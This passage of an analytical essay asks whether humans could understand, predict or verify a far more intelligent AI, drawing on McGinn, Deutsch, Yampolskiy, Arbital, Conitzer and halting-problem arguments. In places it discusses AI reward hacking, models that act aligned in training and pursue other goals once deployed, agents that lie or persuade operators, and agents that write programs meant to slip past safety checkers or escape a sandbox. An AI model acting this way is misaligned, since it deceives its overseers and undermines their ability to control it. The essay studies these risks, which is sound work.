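Grace mentions some weaknesses in the ant comparison herself. Besides language, an ant may lack the concepts to make a bargain, or the memory and stable identity to keep one five minutes later. Humans might also be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us, because an AI may eventually be able to do everything we can.

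I think many readers will see a harder problem in one of Grace's own examples. The simplest message she imagines sending to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is a threat. Someone who can understand an offer can usually understand a threat too, and humans have forced labour out of people who shared their language. Communication also makes lying possible. An agent that can tell us why the bank failed can also lie to us about it, whereas nobody can deceive an ant about the purpose of a hydroelectric dam. Grace has shown that people need not be in the position of ants, who cannot be warned. Whether people would be better off depends on what the agent wants to say, and on whether they can check it against records and instruments that the agent does not control.

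### Tools and the ladder of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to ranking dogs, humans and AI on one scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and criticize both hopeful and fearful accounts for treating it like "a separate species". They argue that human power has come less from the brain alone than from knowledge and tools, since modern people have much the same biology as their prehistoric ancestors but can do vastly more. On their view, an AI should be compared with a group of people with all their tools, including other AI systems.

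In the ozone case, no one could have detected a gas at a few dozen parts per trillion by reasoning alone. Shanks's participants, who could only press a space bar and rely on memory, did rather badly. The dog comparison is therefore misleading if it compares an unaided human with a fully equipped machine.

One reply is that tools do not explain the whole difference between dogs and humans. Dogs have lived among human tools for thousands of years without adopting them. Something about human minds let people invent a detector, teach others to use it and keep the results, so the difference between minds mattered even if humans gained most of their power later. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that intelligence alone is a poor measure of power, but they have not ruled out another such difference between humans and far more intelligent agents.

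A second reply is that an AI system can do the reasoning itself, whereas a tool like a spectrophotometer gives a chemist a number to reason with. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes company heads deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The post objects that a system capable of this hardly seems like normal technology. An executive who defers this way might do very well, as the patient does with his surgeon, but her company's success wouldn't be evidence that she understood the decisions.

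Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that she would still be in charge. They hold that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The problem of speed also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions and regulation slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, so the use of AI there lags decades behind what the technology can do. If they are right, people would have time to find out what an AI system does before relying on it, perhaps as much time as the chemists had. But this delay protects people only where somebody has to approve the system's use. An agent that acted without permission would not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to adopt it.

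## Could some consequences be beyond human understanding altogether?

Several teams of scientists had to work out why ozone was disappearing, but a teacher can now explain it to a class in an hour. A far more intelligent agent might do things whose explanation no human could learn, however good the teacher. Philosophers have long argued about whether such explanations exist, though most were thinking of the human mind rather than machines.

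### Minds with built-in limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as the electron. Human brains also evolved, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can grasp everything. A property we can't grasp could still be real and natural, just as ultraviolet light is real although we can't see it.

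His example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness, which he is sure exists. He considers two ways of finding it. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us tissue arranged in space, and to explain what we see, we only ever need to suppose more physical properties of the same general sort. If we have no other source of concepts, we will never understand the property that links the brain to consciousness.

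The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. According to McGinn, Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his example does little to support the comparison with the dog. He adds in a footnote that our descendants could be far more intelligent, with much bigger brains, and would still be stumped if they kept forming concepts from perception and introspection. The same would be true of a superintelligence that learned about the world in those ways. McGinn allows that a very different mind might succeed, perhaps one that thought about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on the senses. But it would succeed because it was different, and it might not be more intelligent than we are in other respects.

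Thomas Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) applies more directly to the intelligence gap. Nagel was opposing the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. In Edward's reconstruction of the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never understand some truths that we do. We can then imagine beings whose abilities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those people's, and it seems that these beings might understand truths that we never could.

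Edward objects that this only explains why it is natural to believe in such truths. Nagel's opponents knew they were departing from the natural view and thought they had good reasons, which Nagel doesn't examine.

Edward also describes how someone can have all the concepts used in an explanation and still be unable to follow it. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. She knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, but she can't follow the explanation even when they show her on the board, and tests suggest that she never will.

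She could still check that the players are right. If the loser has three possible replies at each turn, a mate in four has 27 variations, and she could play through each one and see that it ends in checkmate. She would know that the player was right to resign, though she could not take in the whole plan at once. A mate in twelve would have 177,147 variations, and she would need a computer to check them.

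### Deutsch's case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, offers the kind of reason that Nagel didn't examine. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

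1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, and brains are physical objects, so whatever a mind does is a computation.
3. A person can follow a computer's instructions with pencil and paper, so with enough time and paper a person can carry out any computation too.
4. Other minds can therefore surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we can make up for both with computers.
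5. So no other mind can explain anything that we could not.

In his reply to Rees, excerpted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

Deutsch rejects the idea that another mind could surpass ours in a way that no amount of computing would make up for. He thinks this amounts to saying the world can't be explained, which is no better than attributing events to the whims of gods. The blog Psybertron quotes him as calling the idea of beings that are to us as we are to animals "a belief in the supernatural."

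On this view, a threshold separates dogs from humans, much as one separates pocket calculators from computers. A faster calculator still only does arithmetic, while even a slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory. This would explain why Vinge's sped-up dog never produces a human insight, and why a human could catch up with any other mind given only time and memory. The comparison with dogs would then be false, because there would be no second threshold for a superintelligence to cross.

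Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Limits to our understanding would therefore be unsurprising, but this doesn't show where they are, since humans can do calculus even though natural selection didn't design us for that either.

### Following rules without understanding them

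The argument's weak point is its last step, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it, as several commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* point out. One cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions written in Chinese by following a book of rules. Similarly, a person could in principle work through a superintelligence's program by hand and write down its conclusions without knowing what they meant.

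In practice, a person working with a pencil wouldn't get far. A large language model can realistically do a trillion arithmetic operations for each word, and a person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per word. Deutsch would give this work to a computer, but then the person would understand even less of it than when doing it by hand.

The same commenter imagines explaining to his kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he forgot a step he could not have worked it out again.

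Deutsch can fairly reply that the child grew up and now understands the subject. People come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, and following rules only helps with this. But a child's brain also develops, and the brain of an adult faced with a superintelligence won't develop in a comparable way. Steps 1 to 4 don't guarantee that guessing and criticising will always succeed. Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them. Deutsch's argument therefore also requires that every explanation can be split into pieces small enough to fit in a human head, or has a summary that small. The explanations scientists have found so far meet this condition, but they are only the ones that humans were able to find.

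A reviewer of the book on the website Fourmilab makes the claim more loosely, writing that humans can explain everything either by persisting or by building the tools to do it. The reviewer counts "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among these tools. But our descendants could understand something without our understanding it, just as a physicist's parents may not understand physics.

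### True theories that nobody can picture

People disagree about these limits partly because they use "understand" in two senses. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes having a true theory of something from grasping that theory intuitively. In its terms, representational closure is a permanent inability to reach the true theory, and psychological closure is a permanent inability to grasp it intuitively.

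Whether people can grasp a theory is separate from whether the theory works. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe understood their theory perfectly well, but it was false. In the usual description of quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Nobody can picture this, yet physicists use the equations to predict how particles behave.

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn shows at most that we would never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, but concludes that we could never have it. This is a little unfair to his 1989 paper, which contains an argument about where concepts come from. But one of its main premises is that nothing we could perceive in the brain would remove the mystery, and he supports it by asking readers to imagine something that would. Failing to imagine it shows only a limit of the reader's imagination, since readers two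 centuries ago would also have failed to imagine how solid objects could be mostly empty space.

Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted McGinn's argument, but acknowledge that they have not shown that human minds can understand everything.

Their distinction also counts against Deutsch to some extent. He told the podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that a theory's testable predictions are "just a tiny, tiny sliver" of what it tells us about the world. By that standard, a person who can only use a theory to make predictions doesn't yet understand much. But the predictions may be the most useful part for someone who wants to know how an agent's actions will affect him.

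A false theory that people can easily understand is more dangerous than a true one they can't understand, because they would be less likely to check a theory they felt they understood. This would help an agent that planted misleading evidence, like the rubber tube in the marble experiment.

### Minds that do not fit into ours

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to show that some decisions of advanced AI are beyond human understanding. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of it.

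One of his arguments uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. If the smaller mind has a million states and the larger has a billion, each state of the smaller must represent, on average, a thousand states of the larger. The smaller mind can't tell those thousand apart, so it can't fully understand the larger one.

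That is correct, but people understand most things by letting one state stand for many. A cook can predict that a litre of water will boil at about 100 °C without knowing what any of its roughly 3 × 10²⁵ molecules is doing, because boiling depends on the temperature and pressure and hardly at all on those details. Other outcomes do depend on details, as when one wrong digit keeps a combination lock shut. The pigeonhole argument proves that people must ignore most of what goes on in a much larger mind, but it doesn't show how much that mind's effects on them depend on what they ignore.

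Yampolskiy applies a similar counting argument to explanations. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all without losing information. An explanation is useful only if it is shorter than the full model behind the decision, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and useful. But the strings that cannot be shortened are those without a pattern, and when an agent pursues a goal, its decisions have at least the pattern of serving that goal.

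His example is a program that approves or refuses mortgages after weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that cites only the two most important facts behind a refusal leaves out 98 others that also contributed. But an applicant might only want to know whether she would have got the loan if she earned £5,000 more. The bank can change that one number and run the program again, and the answer will be completely accurate and easy to understand. She learns something true about what caused the refusal without understanding the program.

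The automata analogy comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression match, because it would have to count the open ones and eventually run out of states. A machine with more memory can do this easily. Yampolskiy thinks people will similarly fail to understand a superintelligence's explanations, because they can hold about seven items in short-term memory and a machine might hold a trillion.

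He then concedes that humans and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", which is close to Deutsch's third step. A person with a pencil can count brackets for as long as the paper lasts. The analogy therefore describes a gap in speed and memory, which can be too wide to close in practice even if both sides can form the same concepts.

Two of the theorems he cites apply to machines as much as to humans. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a superintelligence working in the same system couldn't prove them either. Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem concerns agents that try to understand themselves, whether artificial or natural.

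Yampolskiy also predicts that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and nobody is available to rank at 250, which is ten standard deviations above the average, so we can't use that number to determine which concepts are too hard.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which repeats several of these arguments, quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard on why they matter for safety. Hibbard says that because we will not comprehend the machines' thoughts, we won't be able to sort out the effects of conflicts between their interests and ours. That follows only if we need to comprehend the thoughts to work out the effects, but a cook knows that boiling water burns a hand without knowing what the molecules are doing.

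### The anteater farm

The effects themselves might also be of a kind that people have no concepts for. No human author can give a direct example, because humans can conceive of anything a human can describe. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, avoids this problem by supposing that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' wishes, as the ants conceive of them. Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

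In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. They find this deeply satisfying. They never study anything, so when a disease kills many of the ants, they don't know what to do.

In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, and they still get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ants. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop each one beside a colony, and spear it at once. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. This saddens the humans, but on average the system gives them as much satisfaction as possible.

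Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that an agent collects its reward without achieving what the reward was for. In the usual stories about it, an AI turns everything into paperclips, and readers feel the designers should have foreseen it. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen what happened to them, because they have no concept of a farm. For the same reason, the humans could not explain the farms to them afterwards. He suggests that people might likewise never be able to understand what happened to them.

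The ants would need only part of the explanation. They could learn what matters most to them from the sentence "The humans bring the anteaters", even though it leaves out breeding, land use and the pursuit of satisfaction. Grace made a similar point about trade, which needs very few shared concepts. Real ants could not understand even that short sentence, but humans have many more general ideas, such as cause, harm and purpose, that they can apply to things they don't otherwise understand. A colony that counted its dead could also have noticed, without knowing why, that anteaters killed more ants after the humans began to help.

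Conitzer could reply that a superintelligence might do something whose basic parts, the counterparts of "bring" and "anteater" in his story, have no rough equivalent among human concepts. Nobody can rule this out or give an example of it. His story shows what such a situation would be like, but it isn't evidence that humans are in one.

He considers the opposite possibility under the heading "Not much further to go". An AI might surpass humans in everything and still understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations of people could together. Humans would then be inferior but not in the position of ants. With a lot of effort and help, humans could usefully take part in decisions.

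Conitzer doubts that humans, who appeared only recently, are already close to the highest intelligence possible. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending what people understand. But this would require that nothing significant is permanently beyond them, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics as evidence against it, since people still find it hard to understand intuitively a century after its discovery.

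Vlerick and Boudry use the same example to argue the opposite. Physicists have predicted the results of experiments and built lasers despite their lack of intuition, so that lack is evidence of limits on what people can picture, but only weak evidence of limits on what they can find out. Conitzer's point that humans appeared recently is harder to answer. It suggests that much greater intelligence is possible, but not that such intelligence would involve concepts humans could never learn.

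### Which tasks the limits affect

All sides can agree that people will often fail to foresee what a far more intelligent agent does. Deutsch himself told Harris that the growth of knowledge is profoundly unpredictable. In his example, astronomers searching for alien life keep a bottle of champagne to open if they succeed. To predict when the cork will come out, a physicist would need to know whether there is life on another planet, which matters far more than the pressure in the bottle. If people can't predict even each other's discoveries, they can't predict a superintelligence's. Explanatory universality is a claim about what people could eventually understand, so it doesn't help them foresee what such an agent will do.

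The second task depends mainly on knowing the agent's goals. Conitzer's ants expected protection and got farms because the humans' goal was the satisfaction of killing anteaters, not keeping ants alive. The pigeonhole argument applies to this task only if an agent's goals are among the details that people have to ignore.

Even if the mechanism connecting an agent's action to a consequence is closed to human understanding, people may be able to trace the consequence to the action, as long as they can observe both and compare cases. McGinn holds that we will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, but he has no doubt that it does. People knew that a blow to the head causes unconsciousness long before they knew what a neuron was. The chess explanations and other lessons that a smarter agent might give would help with the mechanism, but people would need them for tracing only if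 they had no way of noticing the action itself.

Limits on the concepts people can grasp would do the most harm to their ability to judge consequences, because they would still know when they were suffering but not what they were missing. In the fifth of Conitzer's memoirs, humans have identified a fungus that is killing the ants, and they could develop a drug against it. But the ants' rule allows the humans to do only things that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony, and many colonies collapse anyway. The ants can tell that they are dying, but not that their own rule stops the humans from saving them, because they have no idea that a drug is possible. Unlike the ants, the surgical patient could have asked about the alternative, antibiotics, even though he could not compare his recovery with how he would have fared on them.

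In the last memoir, humans send ants through space at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. A council of experts has decided that the ants would probably want this if they understood it. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what the ants would want, because ants able to understand the offer would have to be very different from actual ants. If a superintelligence made a similar decision for people, they might be unable to judge whether it was good for them, even after living with the result.

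## Can we foresee the outcome without foreseeing the actions?

The story Vernor Vinge considered most important was about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried to write a similar one, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character far cleverer than himself would do.

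Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the letter but reaches a less gloomy conclusion. Its main example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. The program's makers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so to build a program that could beat him, they had to give up being able to predict its moves. But they had designed the way it compared positions, and they knew it would steer towards winning.

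Like the surgeon's patient, they were unsure of the actions but fairly sure of the outcome, which is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital adds that this idea contradicts the claim that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

Knowing what an agent is aiming for is different from knowing that it will succeed. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Kasparov 4-2 and won the rematch by only 3.5-2.5. Its makers could be sure of the result only against a much weaker opponent.

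### How far the two forecasts can differ

Chess ratings show how much weaker. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players each expect 0.5. If she is 800 points weaker, 10^(800/400) is 100, so she expects 1/101, or about 0.01 points a game. Even if she gets all her points from draws, she will lose about 98 games in 100.

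Now suppose she tries to predict her opponent's moves, and at each of 40 turns four moves look equally likely to her. Her chance of predicting the whole sequence is (1/4)^40, or about 10^-24. Even if she picked the right move 90% of the time, she would get all 40 right in only about 1.5% of games.

Errors in predicting a chess player's moves add up over a game, but they hardly affect the forecast of the result, because a strong player who doesn't win one way will usually find another. Someone can use a formula to forecast the result without knowing how a bishop moves, but the formula requires a record of past games, which a new kind of agent doing something for the first time would not have.

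A forecast of the result can also contain information that a forecast of each move doesn't. Arbital describes a hypothetical chess program called RandomBlue. On each turn, the person playing against it estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but she should expect to do much better against RandomBlue, because it will sooner or later make a blunder that she had thought slightly possible.

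If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and she should expect to lose sooner. The same move by RandomBlue has probably just lost a piece for nothing.

### What the forecast requires

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any given junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. To be confident of this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

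So we can forecast the outcome only if we know the agent's goal and the agent is able enough to reach it. We also need an agreed measure of success, which is easy to overlook because the chess and airport examples both have one. Nobody disputes whether a king is in checkmate or a passenger is at the terminal. But if the friend had promised to drive him "somewhere nice", he could have trusted the friend completely and still not known where he would end up.

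One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing strange about foreseeing an outcome without foreseeing the actions that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20 °C, you know how warm the room will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader is right, and the example makes the idea more credible, since we can rely on the same reasoning for simple devices we understand fully. But the forecast can also fail, because a small heater won't keep a room at 20 °C if somebody leaves the window open in January.

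Another reader suggested that a pinball is just as predictable, since it always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Somebody who knew the chance of each bounce could calculate that, without assuming that the ball had a goal. But a weak player can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities they would give his individual moves. They also have to know that he is trying to win.

Deep Blue's makers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers train today's AI systems instead, and training might produce a goal they did not intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model could do what its developers want during training and pursue something else once in use, even if they had specified their objective perfectly. Greater ability would then make the developers' forecast worse, because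 the agent would more reliably bring about an outcome they had not considered.

People could try to infer an agent's goal from its past actions. Arbital suggests that if what those actions achieved can be described briefly, that may have been the goal. But the same actions can fit several goals. A driver who has gone to the airport ten times may have been going to the cheap petrol station beside it, and his passenger will find out only when the station closes and he drives somewhere else.

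We can sometimes predict a little without knowing an agent's goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, since almost any large project needs energy. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in reply to Vinge that the laws of physics also rule some things out, whatever the agent wants.

Commenting on Vinge's essay, Bostrom went further: he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*). He also thought one might predict what the world would look like after that from the values of the superintelligence's builders, because it would have the power to arrange matter to suit those values. This assumes that the builders manage to give it their values, which alignment researchers are unsure how to do.

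### What a forecast of success leaves out

A correct forecast of success can still leave out most of what people care about. The passenger's friend may run a red light or knock over a cyclist on the way to the airport, and the forecast that they will arrive would still be correct.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared machines that learn to the magic monkey's paw in a story by W. W. Jacobs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes his version, in which a father wishes on the paw for £200. Soon an official comes to tell him that his son has died in the machinery at work and that the company wishes to pay him £200. The father could have correctly predicted that the paw would get him the money without foreseeing that his son would die.

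There are many ways to reach almost any goal, and Yampolskiy claims that the great majority are unsafe. He offers no way of counting them, but the unsafe ones matter even if they are a minority. An agent chooses whichever way best serves its goal, and effects on anything outside that goal don't affect its choice. Sometimes those effects happen to be harmless. Deep Blue's makers had little reason to worry because it could only output chess moves, which can't hurt anyone.

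Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses tic-tac-toe to show why that restriction matters. A person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, however intelligent the opponent is. But suppose the machine could also act outside the game, by using its circuits as a radio to get onto the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. Then knowing the game perfectly would not protect the player.

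Ruling out side effects in the goal would help where people can list them. The father could have wished for £200 "without harm to my family", but he might then have received money stolen from a neighbour. In Bostrom's example of a badly specified goal, a machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts, because that is more efficient. Its makers would have foreseen that it would maximise something, but not that they had asked for this.

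### The air conditioner

People can look for side effects by examining the plan before the agent carries it out. How much they learn depends on whether the agent only has options they wouldn't have thought of or is strongly uncontainable, as the makers of the air conditioner in the first section were to a reader from the 11th century.

Suppose this reader wants to cool his house. If a visitor proposes running river water over the floors, the reader will see the point at once, and might have thought of it himself. He may never have thought of hanging wet cloth across a window, but he has probably stood in the wind in wet clothes, so he will accept that the cloth could work. The wet cloth is an example of the weak kind of uncontainability, because he would not have come up with the idea but can recognise that it is good.

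Then the visitor shows the householder a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. The householder can see every pipe in the drawing, but he knows none of this physics.

He could still reasonably expect a cool house if he knew that the visitor wanted to help and had already cooled several of his neighbours' houses. Under strong uncontainability, he can't judge the plan by reading it, but he can still judge it by the visitor's goal and record.

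Once the machine was running, he would feel the cold but not everything else the machine did. It would warm the air outside, and a typical model from the mid-20th century would contain chlorofluorocarbons, which might leak and damage the ozone layer. The engineers who built such machines understood compression and electricity well, but they did not foresee that damage either. Understanding a plan helps people foresee its side effects, but it does not guarantee that they will.

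The companion article *strong uncontainability* gives arguments for and against the view that a far more intelligent agent would often have options of the strong kind. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated 20th-century technology, even though people in both centuries had human brains, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. On the other hand, chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents.

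These arguments are compatible if the answer differs by field. People understand the rules of chemistry well but the rules of persuasion poorly, and they have often been surprised by what influences them. An agent in a sealed computer that could act only by talking to its operators would therefore still be working in one of the fields where people are least able to rule out outcomes.

An agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Arbital notes that a program less competent than people overall may still come up with something unexpected by searching among possibilities that people find hard to handle. A strange plan is a sign of genius only if we already have reason to think its author plans well, as we do with Deep Blue but not with RandomBlue.

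### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, whose arguments about incomprehensibility appeared in the previous section, also claims to have proved that a superintelligence is unpredictable. By this Yampolskiy means that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even knowing its ultimate goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
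2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This is a more general form of the argument about Deep Blue's moves. It shows that nobody can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions unaided, but it leaves open whether someone could predict most of them. A player who foresees 99 of her opponent's moves in 100 can still lose because of the one she misses, so predicting most moves is consistent with being the weaker player. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance, and says that the makers of game-playing programs could predict that their programs would try to win.

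Predicting an agent's decisions also doesn't always require being as smart as the agent. An engineer could run a copy of the agent and see what it decides before letting the original act, as the neurologist could with a copy of the surgeon's brain. Such a test may mislead her, but when it works, she predicts the decision exactly without becoming any smarter, because the copy did the thinking.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still aim for safer AI. The impossibility doesn't follow from the proof. A programmer can make a chess program check each move against the rules before playing it. If the check is correct, she knows that the program will never make an illegal move, even though she can't predict any of its moves, because every move has to pass the check.

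### A program that detects harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues use a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 to argue that people can't establish in the same way that an agent will never harm anyone.

Turing asked whether a program could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

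Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful if the first ever stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so we could use a perfect detector of harmful programs to solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and conclude that no procedure can guarantee its containment.

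The proof about the detector is sound, but *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, explains why it shows less than the original paper's title suggests. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet schoolchildren can prove Pythagoras' theorem.

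CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons rather than executing programs at random. Engineers could in principle build an AI that surpasses humans at every task they routinely face but never runs arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They claim only that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, and say that in the best case people would have to accept a small rate of error. They point out that we all use our phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

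### Deciding particular programs

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard such questions are in practice. The problem is about Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a small table of rules. One version is to find how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it stops. No algorithm can do this for every number of states. In 2021 mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states, and they had still not managed to analyse about 40 machines with five states.

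They have since settled all of those. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longest-running five-state machine that ever stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one stops. No single method could work for all programs, so the collaborators wrote many, each suited to a large family of machines, and proved the last 13 cases individually. One of those 13 machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by watching the machine run. In 1990 another researcher, Allen Brady, predicted that nobody would ever prove the result.

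A limit on deciding *every* program still allows results like this, but this one took decades, and the machines had only five states. Some six-state machines already pose problems that Blanchard and colleagues believe to be mathematically hard. One machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is false. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, which dates from 1742. Whether a particular program stops can therefore be beyond present mathematics, even if the program fits on a page.

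Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses Goldbach's conjecture to build a program that searches for an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it "opens the safe", which stands for doing anything forbidden. A test that ran the program for a million steps found no violation. People watching the program can see a violation once it happens, but they can't be sure, however long they watch, that none will happen later.

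Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could answer every question about them by running them long enough, but this can take far too long to be practical. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and never will. At a billion steps a second, running that many steps would take about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do nearly as much work as running them for the whole time.

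To measure how often programs cause this sort of trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length, but 128 steps were enough to catch them all. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning it comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker.

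That is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about an agent that might want to get something past its checkers, since it could write the unusual programs on purpose. Pérez-Acle himself says that we can learn nothing from random programs about how deployed agents behave.

A checker can avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting any it can't prove safe. The Linux operating system already does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that people have proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. In one of their designs, a separate program checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any that fail with a harmless one. This works however unpredictable the AI is, provided that the AI always finishes its calculation and the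 checks are correct.

They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. In the proofs above, harm is a labelled instruction such as "open the safe", which a program can look for. The pension plan from the first section contains no such instruction. To write a judge for it, people would first have to say what counts as harm, and the judge would then have to foresee whether the plan would cause any.

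## Can a weaker mind check a stronger mind's claims?

Someone who couldn't have written a plan may still be able to spot its flaws, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but to check a solution you only have to confirm that it keeps the printed numbers and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. This check works equally well however intelligent the solver is.

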